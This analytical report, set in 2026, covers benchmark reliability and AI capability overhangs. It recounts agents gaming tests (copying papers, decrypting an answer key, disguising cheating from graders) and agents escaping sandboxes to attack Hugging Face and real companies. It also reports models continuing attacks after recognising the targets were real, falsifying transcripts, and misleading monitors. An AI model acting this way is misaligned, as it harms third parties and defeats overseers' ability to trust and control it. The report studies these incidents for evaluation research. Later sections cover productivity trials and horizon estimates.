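(The table leaves out five sets of runs that the researchers had picked because they looked suspicious. Between 6% and 22% of those had undeserved credit, which gives no idea of the rate on the benchmarks as a whole.)

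Exploitable tests therefore seem to be common, but how often agents exploit them varies enormously. Exploitation was common on Frontier Science, a set of research-level science problems, because agents could find the paper a problem came from and copy its solution. The table covers the 494 runs that passed out of 960, a pass rate of 51%. Counting the 331 undeserved passes as failures would lower the rate to 17%. Without exploitation, the rate would probably have been somewhere between the two, since the agents might have solved some of those problems anyway.

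Weaker models copied just as readily. GPT-5.5 passed 59% of its runs, and Kimi-k2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed 44%. But a similar share of those passes was undeserved, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 70% for Kimi-k2.6, and chance could explain the difference. Looking up a paper is ordinary web search, so about two-thirds of the passes on Frontier Science are evidence that the test's answers can be found online, not that the models have hidden ability.

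In five cases, Shao and colleagues could compare a score obtained through a shortcut with one obtained without it. The difference ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest came from a fault in the WildClawBench benchmark, which gave full marks for an empty submission. The smallest came from Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.85 and the rest averaged 0.40, though the two groups may have differed in other ways too. These five are the cases that allowed a comparison, so they don't show how far scores on a typical benchmark would fall if its faults were fixed.

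Wang and colleagues mention a less extreme example, IQuest-Coder-V1, which scored 81.4% on SWE-bench. It had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' own change histories. If it couldn't have solved any of those tasks itself, its score without copying would have been about 61%.

A few shortcuts do take skill. In one of Shao and colleagues' specially built tests, an agent had to choose repeatedly between options with random payoffs. It tried about 200,000 possible starting values for the random number generator, found the right one, and then chose the best option every time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes most exploits as simple, such as finding answers on public websites, but reports that they have become more complex as models have improved. OpenAI told one agent to recreate a piece of software, and the agent used a previously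 unknown flaw in the testing interface to copy the original.

### A permitted route that counted as wrong

An agent can also lose marks by finding a solution that the designers missed. In Sierra's benchmark τ2-bench, agents handle requests from simulated customers while following a company's policy. The benchmark's airline policy forbade changes to basic economy bookings, and the marking scheme required agents to refuse them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had found two ways round the rule. It cancelled the booking and made a new one, or it upgraded the customer to a class that allowed changes and then changed the flight. Both methods complied with the wording of the policy but counted as failures.

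Anthropic wrote a corrected version of the airline test and ran three of its models on each version:

| Model | Original | Corrected | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

A footnote in the same document gives Opus 4.5's original score as 67.9%. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were nearly tied on the original test but 10 points apart on the corrected one, so the test's faults had hidden a real difference between them. The loopholes can't account for the whole gain, because Anthropic fixed other errors in the tasks and the marking at the same time. Opus 4.1, an older model, also gained almost as much as Opus 4.5, though Anthropic describes the loophole-finding only in Opus 4.5.

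There is independent evidence that the tasks were at fault. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied the airline section of the earlier τ-Bench, counting a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks led the benchmark to understate leading agents' performance by nearly 50%.

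It is debatable whether Opus 4.5 deserved the marks. Anthropic calls the behaviour exploitation of a loophole, contrary to the policy's apparent intent, and an airline might well prefer a refusal. When Anthropic reworded the policy to make explicit its aim of preventing any route to a change, the model stopped looking for one. The case does show careful reading and planning over several steps, but these abilities are not surprising in a model that scored 98% on the same benchmark's technical-support section. It also shows how an agent behaves when a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose, which the designers hadn't planned to test.

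### Recognising the test

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. During one evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and decrypted the answer key, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an OECD incident database.

Exploiting BrowseComp barely affected the model's score. In March 2026 Anthropic improved its software for detecting cheating, which flagged 11 questions in the multi-agent version of the test. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its score went from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the best single-agent version, the software flagged three more questions, which Anthropic marked wrong, and the score went from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic lists all of these as "unintended solutions"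 without separating cases in which the model recognised the test from other routes to a leaked answer. The number of questions on which it recognised BrowseComp may therefore be well below 11.

An impressive exploit can have almost no effect on a score, whereas simply looking up papers accounted for most of the passes on Frontier Science. Evaluators should count the exploits to judge whether a score is trustworthy, and read the strangest ones to look for unmeasured ability.

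Weaker models also cheated on BrowseComp, at least in some sense. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the multi-agent version too. When the model tried those questions again, it got only 5 right, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Some or all of the 11 solutions may have come from leaks that took no special insight to use.

Opus 4.6 probably showed no previously unknown skill here. Testers knew that models could often tell a test from ordinary use, could write code, and could search persistently, which is what BrowseComp measures. They hadn't tested whether a model would combine these skills without being asked. This is a modest overhang, since each skill had already appeared elsewhere.

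### Agents that left the test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark with 898 known flaws. Agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they had set up. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

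The attack did not raise the agents' scores. An agent passes a task by retrieving a secret string of text called a flag. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the same inquiry, that within about four hours agents had found a general way to produce the flags. OpenAI's marking program would have accepted them. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the program would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. METR concluded that most of the agents wanted to learn how the marking worked more than they wanted to steal answers.

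A faulty test helped cause this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many of them probably involved ExploitGym flaws that can't be exploited under the default settings, but the agents rarely gave up.

Little of the ability was new to the field. An internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol carried out most of the activity, and Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of it to Sol itself. Another company's model, Mythos Preview, had already completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in April. OpenAI's timeline shows an agent leaving a message for others during training on 12 May and another reaching the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed such activity in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't grasp its significance. According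 to The Decoder, an earlier METR report had documented dozens of similar incidents across the major AI companies.

The exception is what the agents achieved together. METR found that they reached milestones none of them could have reached alone, partly because some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to inform the rest. In the notation used earlier, the message board had become part of the harness, and the budget covered 1,200 long runs instead of one. An ordinary ExploitGym score measures agents working separately, so it gives very little information about performance under those conditions. This is the best evidence of a real overhang among these cases, though nobody has rerun the episode without the message board to measure how much it added.

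The incident also depended on the model's inclination to attack, which a test of ability doesn't measure. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions, even though its abilities were the same.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes break-ins at three organisations, and the company added a fourth incident in September. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

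| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and got into a security company's systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and carried on after recognising that the company was real |
| Internal research model | 1 | It broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised that the target was real |
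| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

These incidents are poor evidence of unmeasured hacking ability. Anthropic found that the models in the first three used basic techniques, exploited no complex flaws, and went through a connection that somebody had left open. The earliest case dates from January 2026, so it didn't require the newest model.

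The incidents are more informative about how the models behave. In July Anthropic thought they were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that everything they met was part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that suited the task. It had seen milder forms of both behaviours before, and doesn't regard them as a new kind of misalignment.

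Tests before release had not revealed that the problem was this serious. None had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the setting was real. When Anthropic built a test that did, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before taking such an action, the newer models always wrote that the setting was simulated, which was true, so the 30% rate may not carry over to real systems.

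### What transcripts add to scores

Evaluators learned most of this by reading transcripts. A pass on Frontier Science looks the same in a table of scores whether the agent derived the answer or copied it. The break-ins didn't show up in the scores. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed anything.

Transcripts can also show why a score is too low, and Kirgis and colleagues collect several examples. A bug in the marking of some METR tasks understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, and an overly strict tolerance in the CORE-Bench benchmark understated Opus 4.5's by 17%. In some evaluations, faulty tool calls accounted for at least half of the failed tasks. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) notes that checking whether an agent's tools stayed available throughout almost always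 requires transcripts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a fault that could make a score too high, discovered only after the evaluation was finished. An agent supplied with the official TAU-bench software had real test questions among its worked examples.

Failed runs can also reveal hidden ability. An agent may complete most of a dangerous task but fail at the last step, or it may try to cheat and fail. Kirgis and colleagues mention a run in which OpenAI's o3 searched for a leaked solution, didn't find one, and received the same score as it would have for an honest failure.

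The main problem with reading transcripts is that there are far too many for people to read. Shao and colleagues checked their automated reader against 53 runs labelled by hand. It caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 agents that had done the work. Anthropic's first search missed the batch that contained the January incident. Its second search covered about 481 million transcripts. A simpler filter picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude then examined. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts from OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

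The agents can also mislead whoever reads the record. METR found that they had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only in small ways. One type of Anthropic's monitoring software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning caused the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic now thinks it was wrong in July to make strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what they wrote. Even so, OpenAI found that its current monitors, which read models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI hadn't been running monitors on those tests.

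How thorough a review has to be depends on its purpose. Kirgis and colleagues point out that people can check a handful of suspected disasters by hand, so a search for rare dangerous acts should tolerate false alarms to miss as little as possible. Correcting a score is harder, because the evaluator also needs to know how many of the exploited tasks the agent could have solved without the shortcut. A transcript rarely shows this, and the only direct way to find out is to remove the shortcut and run the task again. When Anthropic reran the 11 BrowseComp tasks on which Opus 4.6's answers had been flagged, the results justified lowering the score by about 0.2 points. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it by almost 0.9.

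## How well do benchmark results predict real work?

An agent may pass a test without cheating and still produce something nobody would use, because a grading program checks only a few of the properties that an employer or colleague cares about. What looks like an overhang may therefore just be a model that is less useful than its scores suggest. Researchers have compared scores with real work by asking software maintainers to review agents' code, timing developers with and without AI, and giving agents whole freelance projects. AI companies have also begun to publish how often agents finish tasks set by company staff.

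### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified allows an unusually direct comparison, because the people who maintain its software projects can review the agents' solutions. In March, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes to the code) by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

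Maintainers can be strict, and they don't always agree. To allow for this, METR also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR treats a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. A model whose patches they would accept on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%.

METR's counts imply that the five models passed the automated tests on an average of about 56% of the tasks. The maintainers would have accepted the models' patches on about 21% of tasks, or a little over 30% after adjusting for the maintainers' strictness. Even with that adjustment, they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

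The size of the gap depends on the 68% figure, which comes from only 47 patches. The true figure could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, and METR's confidence intervals don't account for this uncertainty. The average gap would be about 17 points at the low end of that range and 30 at the high end, compared with the 24 that METR reports, so it is too large to be just an artifact of the adjustment.

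Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 got hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. A benchmark that records only passes and failures would show Opus 4's improvement but miss most of Sonnet 4.5's.

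METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the complaints about style. The comparison favoured the agents in one respect, since METR asked the maintainers to overlook the absence of tests, which projects usually require.

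The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available at release. In one of the three projects, the acceptance rate rose faster than the automated score.

The jobs were also small. The human solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average, so the study can't show how often maintainers would accept a week's work by an agent.

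### Timing developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to find out whether AI saves time even when its patches need repairs. Experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The result surprised METR, partly because the best models at the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified.

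Those tools are now obsolete. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) gave the results in February:

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that presented METR's data as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Both intervals include zero effect, and METR itself considers the data unreliable.

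The trial depended on developers being willing to work without AI, and many no longer were. Some declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

This probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 4 hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without it and 2 hours with it. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 38, a saving of 32%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial will show no saving. One participant described avoiding this kind of task.

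Agents also made it harder to record time. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, so it wasn't obvious how many hours to assign to each task. Some said the quality of the finished work, such as the number of tests or the amount of documentation, depended on whether they could use AI, so the recorded times didn't always cover the same amount of work.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and estimates a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most had a speed-up of 25%, though the highest of 57 estimates is probably partly due to luck. These figures suggest a modest benefit, unless the tasks developers withheld were very different from the ones they submitted.

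METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more confident, and states that the new data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration". That may well be true, but METR bases this view more on what participants said than on the measurements.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. These answers may be too high. Respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding that it slowed developers down. The survey and the trial covered different groups, and value isn't the same as speed. But METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers' estimates in the first trial had been, gave the lowest estimates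 of any group in the survey.

### Whole freelance projects

Trials of this kind measure what people can do with AI. The Remote Labor Index instead tests agents working alone on paid freelance projects, and counts how often the result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

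That is very fast progress, but good scores on other benchmarks can still leave out a lot. GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, even though it succeeded in every completed run on AISI's hardest hacking range and solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 with a suitable harness.

Scores also depend heavily on the choice of tasks, even when two tests are both meant to measure paid work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) uses tasks written by professionals in 44 occupations, and other professionals compare the model's work with a human's without knowing which is which. In September 2025, they rated the best model's work at least as good as the human's in just under half of cases. By December, OpenAI was reporting about 71% for GPT-5.2. But on the Remote Labor Index, the best agent scored 2.5% a month after GDPval's first results.

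Both sets of scores can be accurate. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the files needed to produce a document, spreadsheet or presentation. A freelance project may require an animation, a building plan or a working game, and one serious fault can make the result unusable. An agent that can do many of a job's separate tasks may therefore be far from able to do the whole job, and an employer could not use either score alone to judge how far.

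### What AI companies see in their own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, is useful because nobody chose its tasks for a test. They are whatever the company's researchers asked agents to do. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports, the share completed without human help rose a lot between March and October:

| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
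|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied just as much between kinds of work, so a single average for "AI research" would be a poor guide to some of them. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those involving writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

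All these figures are estimates. OpenAI's September report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), explains that an AI agent classified the outcomes and estimated how long a person would have taken. It left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. OpenAI changed the method for the November figures and, according to EconoTimes, warned that researchers may also have changed what they delegate. Part of the rise could therefore come from researchers learning which tasks agents do well.

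The September report also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be consistent with a success rate of 35% on tasks of less than one day, because the definition of an intern allows for human direction, which the success rate doesn't. In the six months before the report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

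An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can also be worth using if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a person 3 hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and the person does the task from scratch if the agent fails. If checking takes 20 minutes, the average time falls to just under 2 hours. If checking takes 90 minutes, the average rises to slightly more than 3 hours. People whose agents succeed equally often can therefore save or lose time depending on how long checking takes, which may help to explain why the trials and surveys disagree so much.

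OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents useful. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. Interviewees still complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", careless output that someone else has to clean up.

Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its own AI research and development that Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI, this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% six months later. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's. Claude also supplied some of the ratings. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the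 increase. But METR measured improvement by benchmark results on clearly defined tasks, so if benchmarks exaggerate progress in real work, its estimate will too.

### Are the benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

Naam uses the companies' data to challenge the most influential measure of agents' progress. He compares the task length at which benchmarks predict an 80% success rate with the length at which models reach that rate inside the companies. He finds that the predicted length is 33 times the observed length at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

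The factors of 33 and 41 come from comparing the same models in both settings. Naam also compares the best benchmark-derived horizon on 1 September, 26.7 hours, with the companies' internal 80% horizons. It is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The factors of 33 and 41 are fairer, since the larger ones may compare one company's best model with another company's everyday work.

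Twelve minutes seems far too short for agents that finish nearly half of all tasks lasting two to four hours. It is nevertheless roughly what METR's formula gives. The curve METR fits to its benchmark results can also be drawn through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, using about 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two bands:

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's success rates | March | October |
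|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are uncertain because they rely on extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the data, which take two hours. But the table helps us assess Naam's second claim, that the gap is growing because OpenAI's internal horizon has lengthened much more slowly than forecasts predicted. That seems to be true at 80% and much less so at 50%. The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, compared with every 131 days, or a little over four months, for METR's benchmark trend since 2023. If the curve is right, agents at OpenAI improved a lot on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

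Critics have raised several objections to Naam's comparison, and he lists three himself. One is that he estimates his benchmark horizons instead of using METR's own measurements. He takes each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and converts it into hours. Conversion errors could be large, particularly for models beyond the range that METR had measured well.

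METR's later results can replace the reconstruction. In its November tests, recent models reportedly have a time horizon of about a working week. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, and the slope is the same as in METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 4 hours. That is still 15 to 20 times the internal figure, though this factor is roughly half of Naam's for OpenAI.

A second objection is that some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible. A benchmark's designers try to remove such tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make a bad idea work. Impossible tasks can greatly shorten the 80% horizon, because if they make up 20% of all tasks, even a perfect agent can't succeed more than 80% of the time, however short the tasks are. With METR's usual slope, if 17.5% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon is 32 times shorter,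 which is almost exactly the gap Naam found.

Impossible tasks explain much less of the shortfall among longer tasks. A model with a 40-hour horizon should complete about 83% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 76% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed 46% and 35%. Impossible tasks could account for the whole difference only if they made up about half of the tasks researchers delegated. That seems too high, especially as agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks.

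Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, but it's hard to say whether this raises or lowers the agents' success rate. They may do easy tasks themselves because explaining them takes longer, and give agents the hard ones, in which case the success rate would understate the agents' ability on a typical task. Or they may delegate only what they expect an agent to manage, and the rate would overstate that ability. As agents improve, people probably give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

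Another difference, which may matter more, is that METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the company's code, the same task will look shorter on OpenAI's scale. If outsiders needed three times as long, OpenAI's 50% horizon of 2.2 hours would be nearly 7 hours on METR's scale, and the gap with a 40-hour benchmark horizon would fall from a factor of 18 to 6. If a fifth of the delegated tasks were also impossible, the factor would be about 3.

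Nobody has measured either of these corrections, so the true gap could be anywhere between about threefold and thirtyfold. Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is a bad estimate of the work someone can hand to an agent and forget about. His factor of 33 mostly shows how sensitive the 80% horizon is to failures that have little to do with a task's length. (The objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals can't reduce this factor, because it compares OpenAI's models with themselves. It could still mean that the gap is smaller at Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data.)

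### Why a test is easier than a job

Most of the gap comes from how people build benchmarks. A benchmark needs a cheap and consistent way to mark thousands of attempts, so its designers prefer tasks with answers that a program can check. Companies can also train models more easily on such tasks. Models did worse on the judgement tasks in METR's November tests, which Newsroom America summarised. OpenAI's data on what researchers delegate to agents fits this pattern. High-level planning accounted for a minimal share of the text the agents produced, although use of agents had grown for every kind of research work.

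A benchmark task has to include whatever the agent needs to solve it, or the score would be unfair. In a real job, some of that information is in old emails or known only to a colleague. An experienced employee knows which customer always complains, which part of the code everyone avoids changing, and what the boss meant by "clean this up". An agent might do equally good work if someone wrote all this down, but that takes time, and people often don't realise what they have left out.

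Even with full instructions, a test can only check the standards its designers thought to include. The maintainers in METR's study rejected patches that were too verbose or didn't look like the rest of the project. Breaking these conventions doesn't make the tests fail, but it makes the code harder for somebody else to change months later. A benchmark could use human reviewers to check these standards, but it would then be slower, more expensive and less consistent. The maintainers accepted only 68% of good human patches, which shows how inconsistent human review can be.

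Mistakes also add up over a long job, and an agent's chance of completing it depends on how many of them it can notice and repair. If e is the chance of an error at each step, r is the share of errors that the agent repairs, and n is the number of steps, then:

chance of success = (1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent makes errors on 1% of the steps in a 100-step task and repairs none of them, it succeeds 37% of the time. An agent that repairs half of its errors succeeds 61% of the time, and one that repairs 90% succeeds 90% of the time. In programming, an agent can catch many errors by running the code and reading the error messages. But if it misreads a client's wishes on the third step of a design project, the mistake may not show until the client sees the result. The same model could therefore have a long horizon in programming and a short one elsewhere, even if its error rate is the same.

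The software trainer Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, argues that people underestimate how much work it will take to eliminate the last few failures. Going from 90% to 99% reliability means making a tenth as many errors, and in his experience of high-integrity software, each such step is as hard as the one before it. That may not hold for agents, whose error rates depend on training methods that are improving quickly. But the tenfold difference in errors still matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. OpenAI's agents failed about one time in five even on the monitoring tasks they did best.

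Accuracy and dependability can also improve at different speeds. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google's models scores them separately for accuracy and consistency, or how little an agent's results vary when it repeats a task. On the general-assistant benchmark GAIA, accuracy rose from 52.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while consistency rose only from 0.72 to 0.76. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a company deciding whether to rely on the newer model would want both numbers.

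### Work that benchmarks leave out

Even if benchmarks predicted work perfectly in the fields they cover, they would still leave out a great deal. Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford collected more than 10,000 examples from 43 agent benchmarks and used a language model to match them to official descriptions of American jobs. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of their study, gives these figures for three groups of occupations:

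| Occupations | Benchmark examples | US workers | Total annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 8,622 | 5.2 million | $564 billion |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 million | $870 billion |
| Management | 676 | 11 million | $1,326 billion |

Relative to the number of workers, computing had about 27 times as many examples as management. (The examples add up to more than 10,000 because one example could match several jobs.)

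Together, the 43 benchmarks covered 56.5% of the work activities that people do on a computer. GDPval alone covered 47.8%, so the other 42 added less than 9 percentage points. Coverage of general skills was higher, at 85.4%.

This kind of coverage is a generous measure, because a benchmark example needs only to resemble an activity to count, even if it is much easier than the usual version. The researchers also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, to match examples to activities. They looked only at work done on a computer, which excluded nursing, building and most of catering.

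If nobody has tested agents on some kind of office work, they might be bad at it or already very good at it. Programming benchmarks don't settle the question, because programmers have quick ways to check their work that many office workers lack. A large overhang could therefore exist in untested office work unnoticed, but the lack of a test isn't evidence that it does.

### When scores are too low

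Most of these comparisons suggest that benchmark scores overstate how well models do real work, but the same score can also understate what a model can do. METR's merge study contains errors in both directions. Its patches came from SWE-bench Verified runs that Epoch AI published in 2025. In February 2026, Epoch AI made major changes to its harness, test environments and token limits. When it retested the main models, their scores improved significantly.

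The original scores therefore underestimated how many tasks the models could solve and overestimated how many of their solutions a maintainer would have accepted. Nobody has asked maintainers to judge patches from the improved setup. Maintainers might accept more of these patches, since an agent with a larger budget has time to tidy its work, or the additional passing patches might be just as untidy as the earlier ones.

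Faulty tasks can lower scores by a similar amount. In Princeton's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the original τ-bench airline tasks and 71.8% on a cleaned-up version. A customer-service company looking only at the original score would have greatly underestimated the model.

People can also get more done with agents than a benchmark of a single agent would suggest, because they usually run several at once, abandon the failures and correct the promising attempts. By October the average OpenAI researcher was using 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time per day, according to The Rundown AI. That figure measures activity, not results, so much of that time may have been wasted.

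Data on finished work suggests that some of the progress seen on benchmarks carries over to real work. Epoch AI analysed the changes accepted each day from each contributor to the public repository for OpenAI's Codex. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. The estimates could be too high, since the models see only the finished code and may misjudge how hard it was to write. But each change had been accepted into a product that people use, unlike a patch that has only passed a benchmark's tests.

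## Do people get less from agents because of the agents or because of how they use them?

OpenAI's staff now do nearly all their work with AI through agents, while most of its customers have never used one. Customers may be leaving a lot of ability unused, in which case they mainly need training and encouragement. But agents may still lack something that ordinary work requires, and customers would then be right to wait for better ones.

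### The case that the ability is there

OpenAI argued in *Ending the Capability Overhang* that people are leaving AI capability unused. It compared people on ChatGPT's $20-a-month Plus plan, who all have the same tools. A power user, at the 95th percentile, uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. Per message, the power user uses almost three times as many, so the gap comes partly from asking harder questions and partly from asking more often. The average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the median Plus user, even without counting Codex.

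The ratio between users can stay the same while the overhang changes. By OpenAI's definition, the overhang would shrink if everyone doubled their use, and it would grow if a new model could do twice as much and nobody changed their habits. In both cases, power users would still use seven times as much as typical ones. A light user who only wants recipes and help with emails may already be getting everything they need.

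Data on unused tools are more direct evidence. Among people who use ChatGPT Enterprise at least monthly, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning. But most had used both, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of the rest had work that called for these tools. Its comparison of countries is also hard to interpret. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest average use of reasoning, but OpenAI notes that a $20 subscription takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who pay for it there may be unusually keen.

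OpenAI has a commercial interest in this reading. Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, uses the figures to promote OpenAI for Countries, a programme he runs that helps governments adopt the company's products. In another post that month, OpenAI equated seven times the reasoning with seven times the computing power. The company sells computing power, although extra use on a flat-rate plan costs it money, at least at first. The claim could still be true, but any company has a reason to prefer the explanation that customers are underusing a good product over the explanation that the product doesn't suit them.

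Mollick, who doesn't sell a model, thinks GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are already good enough to transform large parts of the economy. In one of his examples, he asked Fable 5.1 to rebuild the novelist Umberto Eco's library in 3D. It couldn't find a floor plan, so it worked out the rooms from videos and photographs, read the spines of the books, and placed about 5,000 it could identify. It marked each book as certain, a guess or unknown. Mollick estimates this would have taken people weeks. He told Knowledge at Wharton that if AI development stopped today, there would still be ten years of disruption while people worked out what to do with it.

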